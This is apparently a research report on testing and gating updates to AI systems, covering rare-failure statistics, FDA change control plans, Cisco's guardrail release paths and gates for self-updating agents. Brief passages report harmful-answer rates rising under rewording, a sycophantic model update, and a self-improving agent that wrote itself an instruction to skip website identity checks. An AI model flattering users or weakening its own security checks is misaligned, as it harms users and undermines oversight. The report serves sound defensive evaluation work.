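In this formula, x is an answer from the unsafe model, and h(x) is 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not. The fraction is the original model's probability of giving that answer, p(x), divided by the unsafe model's, q(x). Suppose half of the unsafe model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely from the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. About 250 of 500 samples from the unsafe model would be harmful, whereas 500 samples from the original model would probably contain no harmful answers.

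Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. They calculate the pattern by comparing the model's activity on safe and unsafe examples. If they steer too strongly, the unsafe model gives answers that the original almost never would, and the estimates become erratic. They therefore blend the two models, or switch to the original after the first few words, and choose the mixture that gives the most stable estimates.

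This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, where it reduced the number of answers needed most when the fault was rare. However, the estimates were checked against 10,000 plain samples per query, so their accuracy is largely untested for probabilities far below one in 10,000.

They also showed that asking each question only once can miss most of the questions that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when each was asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

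Wording mattered even more. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without making them adversarial. The open model Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when asked "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" That was the worst of the 25 rewordings, but a large service will receive all of them.

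The rewrites produced 7,725 queries. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of them to predict results for the other 70%. They estimated the share of queries, s, whose probability of a harmful answer exceeds some threshold. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that threshold is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For example, if one query in 1,000 exceeds it, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will is 63%. The predictions agreed well with the results.

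This was an easier test than a real release. The team went from about 2,300 queries to about 5,400, and a random split presumably put rewordings of the same question in both sets. Importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights, which a company renting a model from another developer doesn't have. The experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying, although Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the method to reasoning models and longer conversations.

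### Where the assumptions break

All these calculations assume that the test resembles later use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment. Suppose a model fails on one in 1,000 questions about mixing two medicines, and one conversation in 1,000 asks such a question. The overall failure rate is one in a million, or ten failures a day across ten million conversations. If a news story makes those questions 100 times more common, the same model will fail 1,000 times a day. Jones and colleagues didn't test their forecasts under such shifts. They suggest forecasting continually from live traffic, which would help more with gradual shifts than with sudden ones.

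People who want a model to fail cause a larger problem, because they don't choose queries at random. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who never adjust their queries after a refusal, but a real attacker can reword the question, try again and tell others what worked. Once somebody publishes a wording that succeeds 19% of the time, the earlier rate of one in a million no longer applies to attackers.

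The 3/n bound also requires independent trials. If a team writes 40 questions and makes 25 versions of each, it has 1,000 prompts. But if all the versions of a question tended to pass or fail together, the team would effectively have only 40 trials, and a run with no failures could not rule out a failure rate as high as about 7%. The rewording results suggest that versions often behave differently, so the true bound would lie between 0.3% and 7%.

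Failures in use may also be correlated, because every user has the same model. An average of ten failures a day could mean ten every day, or none for a year and then 3,650 on the day that some common web page changes. A trial release on an ordinary day would miss the second pattern. Simultaneous failures may also do more harm, since one hospital can correct a wrong answer more easily than hundreds can correct the same one on the same morning.

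Shared weaknesses also make it less reliable to use one copy of a model to check another. Suppose a model makes a serious error once in 1,000 answers, and a checker misses one error in 1,000. If the misses were independent, one answer in a million would be an error that got through. If the checker found the same questions hard and missed half of the errors, it would be one in 2,000, or 500 times as many. The evidence for this kind of overlap comes from conventional programs written by separate teams. Littlewood and Strigini attribute it partly to some inputs being harder for everyone. Two copies of one model have much more in common than two programming teams, so their failures are unlikely to overlap less.

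Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a failure. Importance sampling needs a way to judge harm, and the forecasts need a specific behaviour to measure. If a team checks 100,000 answers only for dangerous instructions, it has run 100,000 trials for that fault and none for flattery. OpenAI likewise had no test for flattery in April 2025. The 3/n bound puts no limit on the rate of a fault that nobody measured. A search for unlisted faults, like the one in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, can add only the categories of fault that the searching system can detect.

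### Ranking by impact alone

If nobody can estimate the probability of a severe failure, a team could leave probability out of the risk formula and rank changes by the worst harm they might do. The pharmacy could set its test priorities this way.

Safety engineers already do something like this. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends stricter practices for more critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way. The airliner software rules that Littlewood and Strigini examined in 1993 prescribed good practice rather than a maximum probability of software error, because the committee had found no method it trusted for measuring that probability.

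Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that matching practices to a system's criticality is reasonable in principle. But they objected that good practice doesn't guarantee a reliable system, and that the industry has collected little hard evidence of how much each practice helps. They would still express the remaining uncertainty as a probability, because otherwise people can't settle which practices give better assurance.

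Ranking changes by impact would create a serious problem for a general assistant, because retraining, a prompt edit or a new setting might affect its answers on any subject. Nearly every change would rank highest and need a full evaluation, even one meant to make the model safer. A team that makes 50 changes a year and can run only one two-week evaluation at a time could evaluate 26 of them, and would have to drop the other 24 or bundle them with other changes. The evaluations would catch more of the common faults, but one with 100,000 prompts would still have about a 90% chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure.

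A less drastic rule would multiply impact by the upper bound on probability instead of by a guess. Suppose the pharmacy has run 3,000 clean tests each on opening hours and on doses, so the bound for both is 0.1%. If wrong hours cost 10 dollars and a wrong dose costs a million, the highest plausible losses are 1 cent and 1,000 dollars per question. When every failure has had the same number of clean tests, this rule ranks them by impact alone. More testing can lower a severe failure's rank, but the pharmacy would need 300 million clean dose tests to bring the dose figure down to 1 cent.

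Drug regulators use the bound in a similar way. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance favours the 3/n rule for assigning a frequency to a side effect that appeared only after a drug went on sale. The rule may overestimate how often such a side effect occurs. An AI team that used the bound would have the same problem, and would hold back some harmless changes only because it had tested them on few prompts.

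Ranking by impact becomes more practical if the team first limits the impact. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing a system's surroundings so that its software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines that don't let anyone assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Under those guidelines, a plant that needs better protection must get it from separate safety mechanisms.

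The pharmacy could require a pharmacist to confirm every dose before a customer sees it. Prompt edits would then be much less risky than changes that removed this check, and the team could reserve its full evaluations for the latter. A general assistant is harder to protect because it answers questions on every subject and has no one to check each reply.

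## Medical AI changes authorised in advance

The pharmacy can decide for itself which updates need a full evaluation, but a company that sells a medical device in the United States generally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before releasing a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get permission for some of these changes in advance. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can release those changes without a new submission, provided they pass the agreed tests.

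### The law and the guidance

The legal basis for authorising changes in advance is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. The section covers medical devices with or without AI. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker can't get a poor device authorised by promising to improve it. The FDA may also require a change plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended.

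Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an older device, called the predicate. If the predicate has changed under a plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before those changes. This rule prevents gradual drift from one product to the next, because otherwise a maker could use a version the FDA had never reviewed as the standard for a new product.

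The FDA's current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), was issued that August and keeps the three parts of a plan set out in the December 2024 version. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also has a decision flowchart and example scenarios. The FDA plans to finish similar guidance for all medical devices, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has published its own guidance for software.

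The FDA's guidance is a recommendation, but an authorised plan is legally binding. In the 2024 version, the FDA warns that departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court injunction.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A maker might plan to retrain a model on new data of the same kind, support another brand of scanner, or improve results for patients who were poorly represented in the original data. The maker also has to explain how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

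The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will carry out and check each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers where new data will come from, how experts will label it, and how the maker will keep test data away from the people who train the model. If the maker plans to reuse a test set, the FDA asks how it will stop developers from learning too much about it.
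- Retraining practices cover which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
- Performance evaluation covers the measurements, the statistical tests and the results a new version must achieve.
- Update procedures cover how the new version reaches users, what the maker tells them, and how it monitors the device afterwards. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for a rollback.

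The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It must also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, each training change in OpenAI's April 2025 update had looked beneficial on its own, but the updated model gave overly flattering responses. A written assessment might not have predicted this, but the FDA also expects makers to test planned changes in combination where applicable.

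Every planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA believes most changes to the indications for use, which describe the condition and patients a device is for, would be too difficult to assess in advance. It may accept a change for one device and refuse the same change for another, depending on the benefits and risks. Minor changes that don't need a submission don't belong in a plan.

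### Retraining a feeding-tube detector

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that examines chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. A misplaced tube can be dangerous, so the software flags suspicious images for a radiologist to read sooner. The maker's plan is to retrain the model on new images so that it detects more misplaced tubes, and to make the software work with more types of X-ray machine.

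The FDA uses letters in place of percentages and gives only a summary of the plan. With invented numbers, and details filled in from the FDA's general recommendations, the process could work like this:

1. The maker collects new X-rays from several hospitals and sets some aside for testing. The test images come from different hospitals from the training images.
2. Radiologists decide whether each tube is misplaced, under a written procedure that covers disagreements. Their decision is the reference standard, the answer against which the maker judges the software.
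3. The maker retrains the model once it has the agreed number of new training images.
4. It runs the original model, the latest released model and the retrained one on the test images.
5. It compares the results with the limits in the plan.
6. If the retrained model meets every limit, the maker releases it, updates the labelling, tells users what has changed and records the evidence.

Suppose the test set has 400 misplaced tubes and 2,000 correctly placed ones from the existing machines, plus 600 misplaced tubes from the new machines. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty from testing a limited number of images.

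| Measure | Original model | Limit set in the plan | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced tubes that it flags | 85% | At least 90%, with the whole interval above 87% | 91% (88.2% to 93.8%) |
| Correctly placed tubes that it doesn't flag | 90% | Whole interval above 87% | 89% (87.6% to 90.4%) |
| Misplaced tubes flagged on new machines, compared with existing ones | Not tested | Whole interval within 5 points either way | 1 point lower (4.7 lower to 2.7 higher) |

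The retrained model passes all three tests. If the test set had contained only 100 misplaced tubes from the existing machines, the same 91% would have had an interval of about 85.4% to 96.6%, and the model would have failed the first test. The second test is needed because a model that flagged every image would catch every misplaced tube but be useless for deciding which X-rays to read first. The third requires the maker to show that any difference between the machines is small, because a comparison using only 20 images could easily find no significant difference even if the software worked much worse on the new machines.

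Comparing each update with the original model prevents small losses from adding up. If a plan let the share of misplaced tubes flagged fall by one percentage point from each version to the next, it could fall ten points over ten updates without any update failing a test. In another of the FDA's examples, an alarm for intensive-care patients, the maker may reduce false alarms only if the model's ability to detect an emergency stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

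The maker measures the retrained model's error rate before release, so nobody has to guess the probability that it will be worse. This works because the errors are common. A model that misses 9% of misplaced tubes will make dozens of errors in a test of this size. Showing that an error happens at most once in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 tests without that error, by the 3/n rule.

### A new function from the same X-rays

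In the same example, the maker uses the same image database to train the model to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the maker still needs a new submission because the plan didn't mention pneumothorax and adding it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Test accuracy doesn't show how doctors will use the new function or how a missed case would affect a patient.

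A change of users can have the same effect. One hypothetical device analyses pictures of skin lesions for primary care providers, and its plan lets the maker support more smartphones and tablets with suitable cameras. Offering the software directly to patients would need a new submission, even though the analysis would be much the same. A patient might decide not to see a doctor because of a wrong result that a primary care provider could have questioned.

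Here too, the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it needs a new submission. The approved plan for the feeding-tube detector could cover a retrained model with every weight changed, while the skin software could need a new submission even if its weights stayed the same. A gate for chatbots could likewise treat a new user group or permission as a new use.

### When a change fails the protocol

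If a new version misses one of its limits, the maker must record the failure and must not release the change. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, which presumably includes problems like a damaged file.

The maker must follow the methods in its plan, even if another method gives good results. In an example about ventilator settings, the maker retrains its model for a group of patients named in the plan but has to use a different reference standard from the one it promised, so the change needs a new submission. The maker can't avoid review by rewriting the plan, because changes to a plan generally need FDA review as well.

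These rules take away some of the discretion that AI companies still have. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its worse results in simulated self-harm conversations. If a plan had made that test a condition of release, OpenAI would have had to hold the model back or ask the regulator to accept its live results instead. This requirement would have made users safer if the simulated results were accurate, but otherwise it would have delayed the release needlessly.

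An authorised plan is evidence that the FDA accepted the tests, but not that later versions work well in hospitals. The FDA expects makers to monitor their devices after each update and recommends giving users a summary of current performance. The maker keeps the detailed test results in its records and doesn't submit them before each release. An outside researcher checking the updates would therefore need performance data from the hospitals or the maker, as well as the public summary of the plan.

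The plans also apply only to software that the FDA regulates as a device. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency eased enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional. A maker of such software may be able to update it without going through this gate.

### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

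The EU AI Act has a similar provision. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements, and must pass a new one after any substantial modification. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. A change to such a system doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

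The Act also covers many systems outside medicine, such as those used in hiring and education. For many of these, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body would have to approve the planned changes beforehand. This makes the exception a weaker gate than the American plan, which the FDA has to authorise. The exception depends on the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. An amending law in force since July 2026 has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

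### What a general language model lacks

The feeding-tube detector suits a plan because it has one purpose, its errors can be counted, and radiologists can usually agree on the right answer. A general chatbot has none of these advantages across its whole range of uses. If a developer listed "better answers to personal questions" as a planned change, no set of tests would be complete, and experts might disagree about many of the answers.

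Setting the tests in advance can also preserve gaps in them. If OpenAI had written a plan for GPT-4o in 2024 based on the tests it was then using for launch decisions, the flattering update of April 2025 would have passed. A regulator might have thought to ask for a sycophancy test, since the problem was already known. The plan would have stopped OpenAI from lowering its standards after seeing the results, but that wasn't what went wrong with this update.

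How easily a device can be tested depends less on the model inside it than on the range of outputs the maker allows. Suppose a hospital used a large language model to sort radiology reports into urgent, soon and routine queues. The maker could test this much as it would test the feeding-tube detector, because doctors can say which of the three queues is correct for each report. If the maker let the same model discuss the reports with patients, it could not test those conversations this way, because they would have no fixed set of answers.

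Planning is also harder when another company controls the model. A maker can't plan for an update it doesn't know about, so a usable plan would need a contract that keeps the old version available until the maker has tested the new one.

### The FDA's ideas for generative devices

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. The discussion paper shows that the agency sees limits in its existing methods.

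According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is concerned that generative AI devices may accept open-ended questions and give variable answers. Their models, prompts, guardrails or retrieval methods may also change, which makes it harder to confine the devices to an intended use. This is a serious obstacle to authorising changes in advance, because a change control plan can't extend a device beyond its intended use.

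The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Neither measure requires an estimate of how often the device will fail, though autonomy does affect the probability of harm, because a doctor who reviews each recommendation may catch an error before it reaches the patient. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), dated 19 October, supports this approach but asks the FDA to refine it. The Chamber, which represents device makers and model providers, among others, warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

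The FDA proposes evaluating devices before release with a competency assessment loosely based on how doctors are trained and examined. A device would first take benchmark tests outside the clinic, and the maker would then confirm its performance in clinical use. This would suit a device that could be asked too many different questions to test each one. But an examiner can assume that a doctor who handles a difficult case will probably handle the same case in different words, and Angell and colleagues' rewording tests suggest that this isn't safe to assume of a language model. Retraining may also change a model's knowledge and habits much faster than a doctor's would change, so the maker would have to decide how much of the examination to repeat after each update.

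The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That could work for a device whose errors soon become obvious, but it would be riskier for one that advises patients directly because, as the FDA acknowledges, some users might not recognise a wrong answer and could rely on it. Complaints would then be a poor measure of safety, and the maker would need clinicians to review a sample of conversations. The National Law Review adds that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the maker's own version of it.

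The pharmacy's assistant could use a plan for part of its work. Suppose it answered dose questions only for 200 listed medicines, took each figure from an approved database and sent every other medical question to a pharmacist. The team could then decide on its tests in advance and, after each update, check the doses for all 200 medicines with many wordings of each question. It would also have to test that the assistant passed on the other questions, which would be harder because customers can ask them in any number of ways.

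## Sorting AI changes into risk tiers

A device maker with a change control plan describes each planned change and its tests in advance. A developer that makes dozens of unplanned changes a month can't do that, but it can define a few risk tiers, each with its own release path. Low-tier changes go out quickly, while high-tier changes get more tests, approval from more senior staff and a slower rollout. Cisco uses two such paths for the filters it runs around language models, and a 2026 proposal applies tiers to AI agents that rewrite their own instructions.

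### Cisco's fast and slow release paths

Cisco's guardrails are filters that check a language model's inputs and outputs and block attacks and unsafe content. A bad update can let attacks through or block customers' legitimate work. *Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) divides a guardrail into signatures, detection models, and the logic that combines their results into a decision.

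A signature is a written rule that looks for particular patterns in text, so engineers can predict its effects fairly well. Cisco uses signatures for urgent fixes and releases them in three steps:

1. Scan all the prompts in Cisco's database with the new set of signatures, and inspect the differences from the old set's results.
2. Run the full guardrails on a large set of prompts in a staging environment. The detection models haven't changed, so Cisco reuses their stored scores, which makes this step quick and cheap.
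3. Release the signatures to customers gradually, after a shadow run if the team wants further checks.

Swanda and colleagues call updates to models and logic "higher-risk" because a retrained model may start to block prompts that the old one allowed. These updates take several days to weeks:

1. Install the new version beside the current one, away from customers.
2. Run it on a selected set of prompts. The model's owners and the threat analysts then study where the two versions disagree.
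3. Write signatures to correct any systematic errors, and repeat until the remaining problems are acceptable.
4. Run the new version in shadow mode in production.
5. Move customers over gradually, with the option of a rollback.

Cisco bases the release decision on changes in three measures. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate prompts that the guardrail flags, recall is the share of attacks it catches, and the flag rate is the share of all prompts it flags.

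Suppose that a million prompts include 100 attacks, and that the old version catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1,000 legitimate prompts, for a total of 1,090 flags. If the new version doubles the false alarms, the total rises to 2,090, and the team can see the problem without labelling any prompts. But if the new version instead catches only 45 attacks, the total falls by just 4%, to 1,045, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation. The team therefore also needs a set of known attacks to measure recall.

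Cisco never edits a released version. It runs each new version alongside the old one, so to roll back, it only has to return customers to the old version, which is still running.

Swanda and colleagues publish no figures on how many bad updates the slow path has stopped or how often the fast path has let one through. CrowdStrike's faulty file contained attack patterns an engineer could read, so readable rules aren't automatically safe. Cisco cites the outage that file caused as a reason for caution and stages even its signature updates.

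### A gate for agents that update themselves

Some agents revise their own prompts, memories or tools based on the results of earlier tasks. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a gate for these updates and gives examples of three tiers, though each organisation would have to define its own.

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | New wording, or a new order of preference among non-critical sources, with the same permissions and tools |
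| Medium | Changes to memory retrieval, the routing of tasks or multi-step workflows |
| High | Changes to sensitive data access, permission for outside actions, financial workflows or safety-related controls |

The organisation assigns the tier before testing, so nobody can lower it after a disappointing result. The tier determines the size and length of the live trial, who approves the update and who can roll it back. A low tier doesn't exempt an update from testing. Every update goes through these steps:

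1. Freeze the update so that nothing in it can change during the tests.
2. Draw fresh test tasks that played no part in creating it.
3. Compare it with the current version on its main goals and with a fixed reference version on abilities that it must preserve. It has to improve at least one goal by a set margin, and it may not lose more than a set amount on any protected ability.
4. Check the automatic grader against a more trustworthy procedure, such as human judges working to a written protocol.
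5. Apply the mandatory checks, such as limits on tools, data and computing resources. A high score can't make up for failing one of these.
6. Run a live trial with limited traffic, permissions or workload, and with stopping rules set in advance.
7. Adopt the update if it passes, or restore the previous version.

Lonkar suggests that shadow mode or approval of each action may be safer than an ordinary live trial for agents that can alter records or start outside processes.

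An update passes the third step only if its result is still good enough after allowing for error. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the lower bound on the improvement is:

d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − w − √(8 ln(1/e) / m)

Here d is the average improvement on n test tasks, and w is the amount by which the grader overrates the update on m separate calibration tasks. The square-root terms allow for sampling error in each set of tasks, and e is the accepted probability that either allowance is too small. For example, with e at about 0.005, if the first update improves by 0.20 on 20,000 test tasks and the grader overrates it by 0.03 on 80,000 calibration tasks, the bound is about 0.20 − 0.023 − 0.03 − 0.023 = 0.124. The update would pass if the required improvement were 0.05.

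An agent that proposes hundreds of updates will eventually get a bad one through by luck unless the gate becomes stricter. Lonkar sets a limit α on the probability of any statistical error over the agent's lifetime, and gives update number j the following allowance for each of R tests:

e = 3α / (π²j²R)

The allowances for all possible updates add up to no more than α because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. Teams may not restart the count after a rejection, so later updates need more evidence. In one of Lonkar's examples, the first update needs about 85,000 observations per test and the hundredth about 232,000. Few teams could afford that many human judgments.

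### A simulation without an agent

Lonkar tested the statistics only with simulated scores and acknowledged that a trial with a real agent is still needed. Each of the 3,000 simulated campaigns had ten updates, each with a 50% chance of being harmful. Harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10. When the grader overrated updates by 0.25, the harmful ones appeared to raise the score by 0.15.

A gate that relied on its grader without checking it accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. The other three probably contained no harmful updates, since the chance that all ten updates in a campaign are beneficial is 1 in 1,024. The gate that checked its grader accepted no harmful updates in any campaign. With 5,000 observations in each sample, it also rejected about a third of the beneficial updates, but with 20,000 it accepted them all.

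Lonkar then made the calibration tasks unrepresentative, so that the grader appeared to overrate updates by only 0.05. The careful gate now accepted a harmful update in every campaign, because a harmful update seemed to improve the score by 0.15, and subtracting 0.05 still left an improvement well above the required margin. A developer could make the same mistake by checking its grader on easy questions and then relying on it for hard ones.

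### Repeated looks at a live trial

A team running a live trial wants to check the results often so that it can stop quickly if something goes wrong. Ordinary significance tests control the risk of a false alarm only if the team looks once, at a time chosen in advance. Each extra look gives random variation another chance to cross the threshold. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of at least one "significant" difference between two identical treatments when researchers test at the 5% level:

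| Number of looks | Chance of a false result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

About half of these false results would favour the new treatment. A team will therefore lose some good updates if it rolls back at the first bad result, and adopt some useless ones if it ends the trial at the first good result.

A sequentially valid test keeps the total risk below its limit no matter how often the team checks the results. One way is to divide the allowed error among the checks, much as Lonkar divides it among updates. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, built a sequentially valid test for Netflix, where developers had been repeating tests designed to be run only once to try to catch faults early.

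Allowing unlimited looks at the data widens the margin of error. Suppose Netflix wants to estimate the share of videos that start within any given time. With 1,000 measurements and a 5% error limit, the formulas from Lindon and colleagues give a margin of about 4.3 percentage points for a single look and 8.7 points for unlimited looks.

Even with the wider margin, the test found large faults quickly. It took about 65 seconds to detect a delay in starting videos and 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some videos from playing. The old method would have taken half an hour or more. Lindon and colleagues also compare the whole range of delays, because a few very long waits may be unacceptable even if the average stays the same. Comparing the whole range would suit AI systems too, since a handful of dangerous answers hardly affects an average score.

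Netflix's faults showed up in data that its software already collected. A grader may have to read a language model's answers to find its faults, and some faults take time to appear. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) extends continuous monitoring to delayed faults and demonstrates the method on devices that run out of memory during a software trial. Users' requests may also change during a trial, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that staged rollouts of models under such changes have received little formal study.

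### Requests on which two versions choose differently

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple way to see what an update has changed. They run the old and new versions on the same requests and record the type of outcome each chooses, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Behavioural drift is the share of requests on which the two choices differ:

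D = (requests with different outcome types) / (all requests)

The table applies this to five invented requests to the pharmacy's assistant.

| Request | Old version | New version | Counts as drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday opening hours | Answers correctly | Answers correctly | No |
| Dose of a child's medicine | Answers with the right dose | Answers with ten times the right dose | No |
| Mixing two medicines | Passes it to a pharmacist | Answers | Yes |
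| Refund for a damaged parcel | Passes it to a clerk | Passes it to a clerk | No |
| Stopping a prescribed medicine | Passes it to a pharmacist | Passes it to a pharmacist | No |

One outcome type in five has changed, so D is 20%. The measure misses the most dangerous change because both versions answered the dose question. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend also scoring whether answers are correct.

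Drift can still detect changes that don't affect the totals. Suppose the old and new versions each refer 200 of 1,000 requests to a pharmacist, but the new one answers 40 that the old one referred and refers 40 that the old one answered. The totals are the same, but D is 8%. The team can read those 80 conversations to find out whether the new choices are better or worse.

Random variation in a model's output also creates drift. If a version answers a question 90% of the time and passes it on the other 10%, two runs of that version will differ in 18% of cases. A team should therefore compare the old version with itself before blaming the update. Abbas and colleagues propose the measure but do not test it in an experiment.

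### One wording edit in three schemes

Suppose the pharmacy's system prompt tells the assistant to pass every dose question to a pharmacist. The pharmacists are busy, so an engineer changes the instruction to cover only complicated dose questions. The edit adds one word and grants no new permissions, and the engineer submits it as a wording change.

Lonkar gives new wording as an example of a low-tier change and safety-related controls as an example of a high-tier one, so this edit fits both tiers. Cisco's scheme doesn't cover prompts, but its reasoning supports using the slow path here, because the effect of the new wording depends on how the model interprets "complicated".

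The drift measure would work well here if the test requests included dose questions, because the assistant would answer some that used to go to the pharmacist. It could miss a second edit that told the assistant to keep its answers short. The assistant might leave out a warning about side effects but would still answer, so D could stay at zero. Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code likewise made the model's code worse without giving the model any new power.

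Testing only the intended benefit isn't enough either. In Commey's prompt tests, the generic rules that damaged one model's citations also raised its data extraction passes from 4 to 22 out of 30. A team that tested only extraction would have judged the edit a success and missed the damage to citations.

A written instruction can weaken security as well. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a self-improving agent system. Misleading test tasks led the system to add a lasting instruction to skip checking the identity of websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after the researchers replaced the misleading tests with clean ones.

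### Permissions and predicted behaviour

The wording edit is hard to place because the tiers mix two kinds of evidence. Some tiers depend on what the system can do and whether anyone can undo its actions, which a reviewer can mostly read from its configuration. Others depend on predictions of how the system will behave.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that uses the first kind of rule. An agent may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It needs approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a change could alter the agent's own permissions. This rule works without software to assess whether each edit is harmless.

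*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends classifying an agent's actions by reversibility and impact, and warns that people who get too many approval requests start to approve them by reflex. Committee members could do the same if a release gate sent them every small change.

A system's permissions are a good guide to the damage it can do with its tools, but not to the harm its answers can cause. For example, retraining a pharmacy's chatbot adds no permissions, but the new version might recommend a fatal dose. Permission-based tiers should therefore also depend on whether answers reach customers without review.

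A change's risk tier also depends on where the safeguard is. If ordinary code sends all dose questions to a pharmacist, a prompt edit can't remove that protection, although the code still has to recognise the questions. If the only protection is a sentence in the prompt, any edit to that sentence belongs in the high tier.

### Mislabelled and split changes

An engineer who wants to release a change quickly has a reason to call it low-risk. Lonkar wants to separate proposing updates from testing them and deciding which risks are acceptable. Abbas and colleagues see a similar conflict of interest when a company sets its own limits on severe failures, since looser limits make more releases look acceptable. They suggest that regulators, independent experts or the people at risk should help set the limits.

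Software can do part of the sorting. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a versioned record of an agent's tools, data access, approval rules and logging, so that a reviewer can compare one release with the next. If an engineer submitted a new refund permission as a wording edit, the comparison would show the new permission. The record also includes a hash of the prompt, a short code calculated from the text, so that editing the text changes the code. The hash would show that someone had edited the pharmacy's prompt, but not that the edit affected doses. As *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out, recording a version doesn't show that anyone has validated the change.

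Random audits could catch some of the remaining mislabelling. Suppose each fast-path change has a 1 in 10 chance of getting a full evaluation anyway. If a team mislabels five changes, the chance that the audits pick at least one is about 41%. The audits would also test whether low-tier changes are in fact low risk. If 60 randomly chosen changes from that tier all turned out to be harmless, then by the 3/n rule, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the tier's changes are harmful.

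A team can also avoid a full evaluation by splitting a change into smaller ones. Suppose the support assistant can refund up to $100, and raising that limit by more than $100 requires a full evaluation. Nine increases of $100 would raise the limit to $1,000 without one. The gate can prevent this by comparing each release with the last version that had a full evaluation, so the second increase would count as $200.

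Lonkar's fixed reference version does the same for lost abilities. If the organisation replaces the reference, it first has to test the new one against the old, and any loss it accepts there counts towards the total. Splitting an update also takes more data under Lonkar's rules, because each piece adds one to the count. In the example that needed 85,000 observations for a first update, ten pieces would need about 1.3 million, even if each exceeded its required margin by as much as the whole update would have. Most pieces would probably improve the score by less than the whole update and so need even more. These rules deter splitting only because Lonkar tests every tier, since splitting would save time if low-tier changes skipped the tests.

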